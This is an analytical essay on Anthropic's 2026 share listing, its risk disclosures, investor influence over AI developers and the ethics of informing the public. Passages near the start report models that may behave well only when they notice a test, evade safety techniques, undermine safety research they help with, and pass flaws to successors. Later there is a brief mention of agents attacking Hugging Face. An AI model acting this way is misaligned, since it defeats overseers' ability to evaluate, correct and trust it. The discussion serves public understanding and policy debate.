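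Anthropic must judge when it has tested a model enough to release it, and according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, it does not guarantee that its protections are adequate or that it has correctly identified which capabilities to restrict. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* notes that the company may find some capabilities only after release, when it might have to withdraw or retrain the model. Testing is also limited because a model that behaves well only when it notices a test could pass every test. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes the September draft, in which the company calls models' potential awareness that they are being tested "a significant limitation" on its ability to assess their safety.

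Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. A model could pass its flaws on to its successors, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that such flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate". The company warns that progress could move "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

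Anthropic nevertheless plans to use its models this way. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the "virtuous cycle" that Anthropic describes to investors as the core of its business plan, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Investors therefore face one risk if the company succeeds and another if it fails.

The company may also be unable to insure itself. It warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the damage from a catastrophic AI incident, and that even for smaller losses it might not get cover on reasonable terms, "or at all" (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The article compares this with the early market for insurance against hacking, when insurers excluded the risk from ordinary policies and later sold separate cover. Insurers have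 already begun excluding AI, with 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies filed by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law. Shareholders would bear an uninsured loss up to the value of their shares, and the victims would bear the rest.

Throughout the section, Anthropic describes dangers to the world as dangers to its business. It warns that even an accident with a rival's model could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business". Refusing to do something dangerous can also be a business risk. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Claude because Anthropic would not let its models be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, Anthropic listed the resulting dispute with the Pentagon among its risks, as a possible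 cause of "significant reputational harm". This is how single materiality should work, since shareholders can lose money when a company acts on its principles as well as when it is reckless.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed its shares in June 2026, devoted about 38 of the 277 pages in the main body of its prospectus to risk factors, according to Wang and Soni. That is about 14%, compared with 28% for Anthropic. This suggests that Anthropic was more forthcoming, but the evidence is weak because SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access, and a long list of risks can be repetitive.

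### Does the warning inform anyone?

Companies have good reason to list many risks even if nobody reads them, because leaving out a material risk can lead to a lawsuit, while adding one more warning costs almost nothing. Courts also tend to dismiss complaints about a failed forecast if the company gave specific enough warnings alongside it. Jay Ritter, who studies share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz found much of Anthropic's filing repetitive and complained that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice.

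The threat of lawsuits can also make a warning more credible. Amodei can write about human extinction in an essay without much legal risk, but The State of AI points out that a company is legally liable for the statements it makes in its risk factors to people deciding whether to buy. But a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a possibility. Facebook told investors in 2017 that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2023, and the Supreme Court left the ruling in place.

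Anthropic's filing does better than Facebook's on this point because it reports things its models have already done. In its weaker summary of the risks, the company wrote only that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that some of this had already happened.

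Research on other companies suggests that risk factors can inform investors if they are specific. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016) that share prices react more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors name particular people, places and amounts. But Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen showed in *Lazy Prices* (2020) that investors are slow to notice what companies disclose. When companies substantially changed the wording of their reports, their shares tended to do worse over the following months, and changes to the risk factors were among the best predictors of this.

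Anthropic's existential warning describes the magnitude of the danger but doesn't estimate its probability, which is the most important omission by the standard in *Basic*. According to Nolan, Amodei has publicly put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic could fairly object that this is a personal guess about the whole industry, and that a number in a prospectus would look more precise than it is. It could still have said that its chief executive holds this view and explained why he continues to build AI.

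The company said less about how it will weigh safety against speed. According to Wang and Soni, the September draft did not disclose spending on safety research, although Anthropic said separately that month that safety work had used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July. The draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier. When the company's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei promised to pace the training and release of models, taking "as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, DMNews reported. Investors and the public need to know which will take priority if that cadence and that promise conflict.

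Investors could not easily question Anthropic, because the SEC restricts what a company may say outside its prospectus while it is selling shares. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that the company declined to comment on its filing, citing these quiet-period rules.

On balance, the risk factors are informative, mainly about what Anthropic's models have already done. They are much less useful on how likely a disaster is or what the company would give up to prevent one. Investors bought $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each, and the price rose 17% on the first day. They may not have read the warnings, or they may have read them and correctly concluded that the worst ones made no difference to which shares to buy.

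Anyone can read an S-1 for free, so Anthropic's disclosures to investors also reached people who will never own a share. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the risks in a letter to Amodei, arguing that they needed more scrutiny before becoming "intertwined with the public capital markets". DMNews observed that the company had to warn people buying its shares, but nobody consulted the rest of the public. Investors who dislike the risk can decline to buy, a choice the public doesn't have.

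### What other large companies acknowledge

Few large companies disclose as much about AI as Anthropic did. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined the world's 100 largest companies by market value in December 2025 and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to find passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, then had people check the results. A passage counted if it recognised that a risk existed or was relevant, even if the company did not say what it was doing about it.

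Even by this lenient standard, 32% of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimate that 62% of the 1,000 largest acknowledged none, give or take about eight points. Five risks made up more than half of the acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluing of human creativity. Almost no company mentioned dangerous capabilities or the pressure to race at the expense of safety, both of which experts had rated among the most severe risks.

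The team compared these results with its earlier survey of 272 AI risk experts, who had rated how vulnerable each industry was to each risk and how responsible each kind of company was for dealing with it. Companies in industries more vulnerable to a risk were more likely to acknowledge it, although most still didn't. Companies that the experts held most responsible for a risk were no more likely than others to acknowledge it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the danger they are best placed to prevent.

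Single materiality would produce much the same pattern, because under it companies report what could hurt them, not the harm they could do to others. Discrimination already leads to lawsuits and fines, but few companies have yet lost money because a model was misaligned. Developers may also have judged misalignment too speculative for an annual report, or may be working on it without saying so. Saeri and colleagues accept that disclosure is an imperfect sign of what a company does, as it was for the White House commitments. The sample excludes Anthropic and OpenAI because neither had listed its shares when the researchers chose it, so the 15% figure does not cover all frontier developers.

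The researchers recommend asking every company about a standard set of AI risks, plus others specific to its industry and role, and about its safeguards against each. Greenhouse gas reporting offers some support for this approach. Companies first reported inconsistently, then adopted a common format that governments later made compulsory. When Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European ones. The risk that a model will escape control is much harder to measure than tonnes of carbon, so an AI standard would probably have to start with things companies can count, such as incidents, failed tests and money spent on safety.

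### What private companies need not disclose

A company that doesn't sell shares to the public can avoid nearly all of this. American law lets it raise unlimited money from wealthy people and institutions without publishing a prospectus, on the theory that such investors can look after themselves. They can ask for internal information before they invest, and often get it if they promise to keep it secret. Securities law bars a private company from lying to them or misleading them with half-truths, but doesn't require it to publish accounts, list its risks or disclose cyberattacks to the general public. Other laws may still apply, including SB 53, which covers large developers whether or not they are listed.

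Companies can become very large before they publish any risk factors. Anthropic's last private funding round valued it at $965 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), and it had published none by then.

OpenAI is still private. It once warned investors on its website that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because nobody could be sure what role money would play after human-level AI arrived. The warning was frank, but it was voluntary and contained little about the dangers of the company's models. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public only because the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them. They showed an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion.

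OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft S-1 in June 2026, the same month as Anthropic. The draft presumably contains a section on risk factors, written before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. By the end of September, Altman had signalled that, because of mounting safety risks, OpenAI would not go ahead with the listing. A company must publish its drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If OpenAI never reaches that stage, it will not have to publish what it told the SEC about the dangers of its models.

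## Can investors make a company safer?

Shareholders who learn that a company's product is dangerous can sell their shares, vote for change, write to the directors or do nothing. Economists and fund managers disagree about what shareholders should do. Shareholders who want a safer company need some power over it, and most AI companies give them very little.

### What do investors owe?

Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend six more months making it safer. Waiting would cost the company $2 billion in profit. It would also spare other people $10 billion of expected harm that no court would make the company pay for.

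The economist Milton Friedman would have told the company to go ahead with the release. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), he argued that managers work for the owners and should make them as much money as they can within the law and "ethical custom". A manager who gives up $2 billion to protect strangers is in effect taxing the shareholders, though nobody elected him. Shareholders who care about the strangers can give away their own dividends, and lawmakers can forbid the release. This division of labour is sensible if lawmakers do their part, but the American AI sector remains largely unregulated at the federal level, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

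Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that shareholders are ordinary people who care about more than money. Friedman's advice to give privately works only if donations can repair the damage as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Here they can't, because $2 billion of donations won't undo $10 billion of harm. Hart and Zingales would let the shareholders vote, and the company would wait if most of them were willing to give up $1 to spare strangers $5 of harm. But funds cast most of the votes, on behalf of savers whom they seldom ask.

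A third view leads to the same answer without relying on anyone's generosity. Large pension funds own shares in nearly every listed company, so when one company causes harm, they also own many of the businesses it harms. James Hawley and Andrew Williams, who developed the idea around 2000, called such funds universal owners. If a fund owns 1% of the developer and 1% of every other listed company, and half of the $10 billion of harm falls on listed companies, waiting costs the fund $20 million and saves it $50 million.

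A universal owner also gains nothing when two developers race. In the earlier game, each company gained by releasing first only because it took business from the other, so an investor who owned both would want both to wait. (Competition authorities worry about common owners for a similar reason, since these owners may also prefer that companies not compete on price.) But a universal owner counts only harm that reaches its portfolio, so it has little financial reason to care about victims who own no shares and work for no listed company.

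In the summer of 2025, American state officials argued over how much fund managers should try to influence the companies they invest in. One side came mostly from Republican-led states. Its letter, the Utah State Treasurer's *Letter from 26 State Financial Officers to Asset Managers Regarding Fiduciary Duty* (2025), asked fund managers to serve only savers' financial interests and to keep their engagement with companies "minimal to begin with". In *State Officials’ Letter to Asset Managers*, Cohen, Ma and colleagues (2025), a group of seventeen state and city officials, answered that a fund whose holdings span the economy can't avoid owning the largest companies and so must be free to press them. Both groups said they were protecting pensioners' returns.

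### What private money has asked for

Investors have the most power just before they invest. In 2021, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to AI safety research, used that power to help a safety-minded company get started by leading Anthropic's first large funding round.

In 2025, OpenAI's investors used their financial leverage to seek shares in a new for-profit company. They made about $19 billion of funding, almost half of what OpenAI had raised in the past year, depend on receiving those shares, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Executives Rattled by Campaigns to Derail For-Profit Restructuring*. Until then, OpenAI had been a subsidiary of a nonprofit and had issued no ordinary shares, an arrangement most investors disliked.

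Anthropic's pledge to pause stayed in place while the company's value rose from about $4 billion to $183 billion. Anthropic dropped the pledge in the month it raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (2026) lays out these dates but does not claim that investors asked for the change. Nothing public suggests that they did, or that they tried to prevent it.

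### Five days in November 2023

Investors can get their way without formal power, as they did at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 the board of its nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal shortly before the public did.

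Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

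It is unclear how far the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman was about safety. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that worries about product safety had not caused it. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes on several occasions. A board that did want to stop a dangerous project would face the same pressure from staff and Microsoft. It could dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't make the staff stay or Microsoft keep supplying computing power.

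### Votes at the big four

Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which all develop AI and have listed shares, have to deal with shareholder proposals. A shareholder who has held enough stock for long enough can put a request on the ballot at the annual meeting. The vote is usually advisory, so directors may ignore even a majority, though they tend to respond once support reaches about a third. These are some of the votes on AI:

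| Meeting | What the proposal asked for | Approximate support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | A report on AI and misinformation | 21% |
| Meta, May 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | 17% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | A board committee to oversee AI | 10% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | A report on AI and misinformation | 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | A report on how it obtains training data | 36% |

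The figures for Meta and Alphabet understate support among outside shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of the votes at Meta, so 17% support overall was more than two-fifths of everyone else's votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held about 51% at Alphabet, so 18% support was more than a third of the rest. Amazon's founder has no such block, so most of its shareholders didn't want the committee.

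Small investors can change a company's board if large funds vote with them. In 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, got three directors elected to the oil company's board because big index funds supported it. The same campaign would have failed at Meta or Alphabet, where the founders control most of the votes.

Companies can also now keep shareholder proposals off the ballot more easily. Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude one would normally ask the SEC whether it objected. The SEC then said it would stop answering most of these requests, leaving companies to rely largely on their own judgement. Steiner, Frerichs and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Letter to SEC Chair Paul Atkins*, warned on behalf of state and city finance officials that the SEC was weakening the "feedback mechanism between the marketplace and its regulator".

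### Letters to Anthropic

Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 tested what investors could obtain from a developer that needed their money. At the end of September, the company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments but had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

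Mark Levine, who oversees New York City's public pension funds as its comptroller, asked Amodei in October to pause Anthropic's listing until the company had dealt with concerns about safety and governance. He thought the White House accord wasn't enough. In his letter, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*, he wrote that prudence should apply to "the timing of an IPO" as well as to the pace of development. Levine's argument was mainly about protecting returns, and he told Bloomberg that a catastrophic accident after the listing would be disastrous for the shares.

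Levine had little to bargain with. The city's funds held about $330 billion, of which about $7 million was in Anthropic. He couldn't credibly threaten not to buy more shares, because the funds track the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, and would buy Anthropic automatically once the index included it.

Six state financial officers asked Anthropic for a safety plan, voting reform, and estimates of what delays of 6, 12 and 24 months would cost. The last request was the cleverest because it put a safety question in financial terms that investors can use. Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary is believable if a year's delay would cost 5% of the company's value, but if it would cost half, investors should expect heavy pressure to break the promise. Anthropic would have had reasons to refuse, since a forecast can help competitors and give shareholders grounds to sue if it proves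 wrong.

SOC Investment Group, which works with pension funds tied to trade unions, first asked Morgan Stanley, an underwriter (a bank that sells new shares to investors), to postpone Anthropic's offering. On 10 November, the day Anthropic set its price range, the group published a second letter urging caution. Some opponents of AI regulation wanted a delay too. According to DMNews, David Sacks, an investor close to President Trump, had said in September that the offering "must be paused" until someone investigated Jacob Coxon's claims.

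Anthropic opened talks with Levine after his letter, according to Teleborsa's *Anthropic dialoga con Comptroller di New York dopo la lettera* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Five weeks after the letter, the shares were trading and the founders still controlled most of the votes. Anthropic had earlier moved the offering from October to November because its advisers wanted to show investors third-quarter results, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*. A source said the company had chosen the new date before former staff started the public debate about safety.

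Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* reported that much larger investors were pushing for a lower valuation of Anthropic in early November. They cited the company's losses, its spending commitments and a fall in technology shares. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, counting all the shares it might have to issue, compared with the $2 trillion that people had discussed a month earlier.

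Even so, demand was strong enough for Anthropic to charge $83 a share, above its range of $70 to $78, and to sell 980 million shares instead of 825 million. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other technology companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Several of them sell the company chips or computing power, so they would lose business if Anthropic slowed down.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17. They fell 8.5% the next day and on 24 November closed at $81.91, below the offer price for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. Analysts blamed a wider sell-off in technology shares, the high price and how Anthropic had allocated the stock. Neither the jump nor the fall is good evidence of what investors think about safety.

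### Does refusing to buy help?

When a saver refuses to buy a company's shares, someone else usually buys them. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021) that the divestment they studied had raised the targeted companies' cost of capital too little to change their decisions. Refusal should matter more when a company needs to raise as much new money as Anthropic does, but only if a large share of investors refuse together.

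Index funds, which copy a market index, can't easily join them. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that these funds could buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. In May, ten state attorneys general raised the same problem about OpenAI in a letter to the SEC about Altman's personal investments. They warned that state pensions would probably become "forced buyers" once the company listed, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

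Pension managers who can choose their investments have mostly based their decisions on price. North Carolina's treasurer declined to buy SpaceX shares directly because he thought they were too expensive, but committed about $250 million to Anthropic, according to AllMind's *North Carolina Treasurer passes on SpaceX citing valuation concerns; favors OpenAI, Anthropic*. He expected the state to own SpaceX shares anyway through index funds.

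### Structures that keep investors out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both limited investors' power, partly so that shareholders can't force them to put profit before safety. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

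This status allows directors to choose safety but barely requires them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, not people harmed by a model. At a listed company, those shareholders need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, that is about 24,000 Anthropic shares. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* that, according to experts, Anthropic also has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

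Anthropic added a second layer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company set it up with five trustees who have no financial interest in Anthropic's success, according to its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect directors, and the number it may elect rose in stages to four of the present seven. That majority of the board could in principle replace a chief executive who insisted on a reckless release.

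The seven co-founders hold another special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote, and they effectively choose the other three directors. People who bought stock in November therefore can't outvote the founders on anything, even if they all vote together. Shareholders can abolish the trust only if all seven co-founders consent and a majority of the voting shares approves. If all seven agreed, their 50.1% might supply most or all of that majority, depending on how the company's charter counts the votes.

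Roberto Tallarita of Harvard's law school told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a fight over delaying a model. Something very similar happened at OpenAI in 2023. Stavros Gadinis of Berkeley's law school gave NPR some evidence in the trust's favour. He said agreement between trustees and founders had helped Anthropic hold back its Mythos model for several months, though he noted that the company believed it was ahead of its competitors then. The trust will be most useful, and hardest to sustain, when trustees and founders disagree.

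The attorneys general of California and Delaware can enforce OpenAI's structure from outside the company. Investors wanted an ordinary company, and OpenAI at first planned to end the nonprofit's control. Former employees, supported by Hart, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked the attorneys general to stop the plan, according to AP's *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker*. OpenAI dropped it in May 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and investors received their shares.

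California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been ready to sue but instead obtained guarantees about the foundation's independence and at least three weeks' notice of major changes to the company's structure or mission, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI’s Promise to Stay in California Helped Clear the Path* (2025). The agreement also bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security. That is stronger on paper than Anthropic's duty to balance, but most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the agreement took effect, so they were largely supervising themselves. Outside enforcers can come under pressure too, as when OpenAI hinted during the talks that it might leave the state.

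### Who guards the founders?

The votes that protect Anthropic's safety work from shareholders also protect its founders from shareholders who want more safety. Shareholders can't vote the founders out for a long training pause, even if the share price falls 30% during it, but Levine also can't vote them out for releasing a model he thinks is unsafe. He had made the same objection to SpaceX. In May he and two other pension officials told the company that its planned structure would be the most favourable to management of any listing that size, according to NYC Comptroller (2026). Thirteen investors and officials wrote again in June, and SpaceX listed the same month.

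So far the shield against investor pressure has probably done more to protect safety than to harm it, because the investors with the most money have asked for shares, growth and a lower price. That could change, since some of Anthropic's existing investors said in September that a slower release schedule wouldn't hurt near-term earnings, and funds that own the whole market have reasons to fear a disaster.

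Founders with secure votes can still have a strong financial interest in the share price. Each of Anthropic's co-founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion after the listing, so a safety decision that cut the share price by 10% would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. If they kept their pledge to give away 80%, each would personally lose about $400 million, and the causes they meant to support would lose the rest. Employees held an estimated $232 billion, so a pause would cost them money too.

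The trustees are in a better position to judge, because they have no shares to protect. Anthropic could keep them and still give ordinary shareholders more say. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large American pension funds, wants unequal voting rights to expire within seven years of a listing. If the founders' 50.1% expired but the rule requiring their unanimous consent remained, outside investors couldn't abolish the trust by themselves. The founders could still help abolish it, though. To prevent that, Anthropic would have to give somebody outside the company a say, as OpenAI had to do with Bonta.

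## What is the public entitled to know, and what may be kept secret?

By law, Anthropic had to tell buyers what could go wrong before it could sell them shares. Those buyers chose the risk, expect a profit in return and can sell if they change their minds. Hugging Face users who had to change an access token in July had none of these advantages.

Investors and the public overlap, because many savers own shares through index funds and many people who face the risks of AI also enjoy its benefits. But investors get a prospectus because they are about to make a deal, and the public has made no such deal. If the public has a right to information, it needs another basis, and the most promising is the ethics of exposing other people to danger.

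### Exposing people without asking

Robert Nozick, an American philosopher who defended a minimal state, asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how unlikely a harm must be before you may expose someone to the risk of it. He found no principled place to draw the line. He also objected to allowing any risk as long as whoever imposes it pays for the harm. If anyone could break your arm provided they paid you afterwards, he argued, people would live in fear, and those whose arms were never broken would get no compensation for it.

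Nozick's argument supports a right to information, though he wasn't writing about one. Consent, and sometimes compensation, can make a risk acceptable, but someone who never hears about the risk can't consent to it or claim compensation.

Requiring everyone's consent would be too strict, since nobody could then drive a car. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes an alternative in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He starts from a right not to be put at risk by others, but allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, and in return they all get to travel. The risk from frontier AI is less mutual, because a few companies endanger a great many people who do not endanger them. Frontier AI could still pass Hansson's test if its benefits, such as new medicines, were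 large and widely shared. But people can't judge whether the arrangement works to their advantage if only the companies know the size of the risk.

T.M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, holds that we should follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines a city that must dig up hazardous waste and move it somewhere safer. Some will escape into the air however careful the workers are, so officials fence the site and warn residents to keep away. A resident who hears the warning and goes to look anyway has a weaker complaint than one whom nobody warned, because the city gave the first person a fair chance to avoid the harm. The city still owes its residents the fence as well as the warning.

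A warning is less useful when people can't protect themselves. A hospital that hears about a new kind of cyberattack can strengthen its defences, but nobody can take shelter from a loss of control over AI. People need to know about that risk so that they can object, vote or demand that the developer stop. They also need the developer's reasons for continuing, because they can't challenge reasoning they haven't seen. These arguments support a duty to give the public notice and reasons, which is much weaker than a duty to obtain its consent.

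OpenAI's own view of safety depends on outsiders being informed. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki have compared AI to cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They want organisations and individuals to be able to "anticipate, withstand, adapt to, and rapidly recover from" disruptions that AI causes, but nobody can anticipate a danger that the developer keeps secret.

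### When telling people does harm

Nick Bostrom, the Swedish philosopher who coined the term "information hazard", sorted these hazards into types in his paper "Information Hazards" (2011). A data hazard is specific information that someone could use to do harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, such as building a bomb from nuclear fission. An attention hazard arises when publicity draws people to dangerous facts that are already available.

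Data hazards justify keeping recipes secret, but they rarely justify concealing that a danger exists. According to DMNews, Anthropic warned investors that its strongest models might offer "meaningful assistance" to anyone developing a chemical or biological weapon. That warning contains nothing a weapon-maker could use, though it creates a small attention hazard by suggesting which tool to try. Anthropic can reduce that hazard by blocking such requests. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't, so it has a stronger reason to find out before publication whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

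Trade secrets are a weaker reason for secrecy. A developer may have spent billions working out how to train a model, and publishing the method would give it to rivals. Knowing how often the model deceived its testers would help them much less. If a safety report reveals something valuable, the company can remove that part and say what kind of information it removed. Under California's SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

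The sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed decades of research on disasters in *Panic: Myth or Reality?* (2002) and found that panic is rare and that people in danger usually help one another. Officials still often fear that bad news will cause panic, and people can overreact. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave. That was a few thousand people, but about 140,000 left the area. They had spent two days hearing contradictory accounts from the company and the authorities, so the episode supports giving clear, early information at least as much as it supports silence.

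Some critics think AI companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful. DMNews reports that the investor David Sacks has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. Sceptics called this publicity, and OpenAI released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. In Anthropic's defence, Amodei signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, long before any share listing. But the company was already raising private money by then, so the early date doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

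A vague warning makes good advertising because it suggests power and can't be checked. A test result that an independent evaluator has confirmed is harder to use this way. The complaint that companies' warnings are marketing is therefore a complaint about imprecise disclosure, and requiring companies to say less would leave the public worse off.

### The physicists who kept quiet

A well-known precedent for scientific secrecy is physicists' withholding of results on nuclear fission. The discovery that uranium atoms could split became public in January 1939, and newspapers were soon speculating about bombs. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist working in New York, feared that Germany would build one. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival team in Paris, suggesting that they might need to keep quiet if splitting atoms turned out to release spare neutrons, which could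 split more atoms and start a chain reaction.

The attempt at secrecy failed. Szilard and Enrico Fermi delayed their own results, but the Paris team published in March and refused to stop, and the Americans then published too. In late April the Paris team estimated that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. Within days two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about the prospect of a new explosive.

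Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Europe was at war. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee, which held back the dangerous ones until the war ended. Authors had their submission dates on record, so they didn't lose credit by waiting to publish.

People often add that this secrecy denied Hitler a bomb. Fermi had measured how well graphite would work in a reactor and kept the result secret, while a mistaken German measurement made graphite look useless. The historian Mark Walker gives a more complicated account, in which German army scientists learned that very pure graphite might work but thought it too expensive to make. Secrecy could also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin.

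The physicists' secrecy is therefore a narrower precedent than it first appears. They hid measurements from an enemy, and the public could already read that a bomb might be possible. They also told their governments, and in August 1939 Szilard drafted the letter that Albert Einstein signed to warn President Roosevelt. The 1940 committee had no product to sell. An AI company that conceals a test result from its regulator and neighbours can't cite any of this in its defence.

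Secrecy also spread once the army was in charge. In July 1945 it tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico without warning the families who lived nearby, and explained the flash as an explosion at an ammunition store. Those families needed to know about the fallout, but not how the bomb was designed.

### What happened when factories had to publish

A disaster led to the most closely studied disclosure law. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Eight months later a leak from the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to hospital. In 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which required factories above a certain size to report each year how many pounds of some 300 listed chemicals they had released. The Environmental Protection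 Agency (EPA) published the figures, but the law set no limits on the releases. A factory could keep a chemical's name secret if it justified the secrecy to the EPA, but the EPA still published the quantity.

The agency first published company figures in June 1989. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with larger releases. Publicly traded companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the first day. The loss was a small fraction of most companies' value, but it showed that investors had learned something from the figures.

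In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shabtai Konar and Mark Cohen found that the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries. This is some of the best evidence that publication alone can change conduct. It doesn't prove that the fall in share prices caused the cuts, since a company with an unusually bad first year would probably have improved anyway.

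Across all factories, reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Critics have questioned how much of that decline was real. Factories mostly estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and some large reductions came from reclassifying waste. Other rules, including the stricter Clean Air Act of 1990, took effect in the same years. The totals also count a pound of a mild irritant the same as a pound of a carcinogen. In 2006, Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared the reports with readings from the agency's air monitors. The monitors did not always show declines as large as those reported, and the reports for lead and nitric acid looked especially doubtful.

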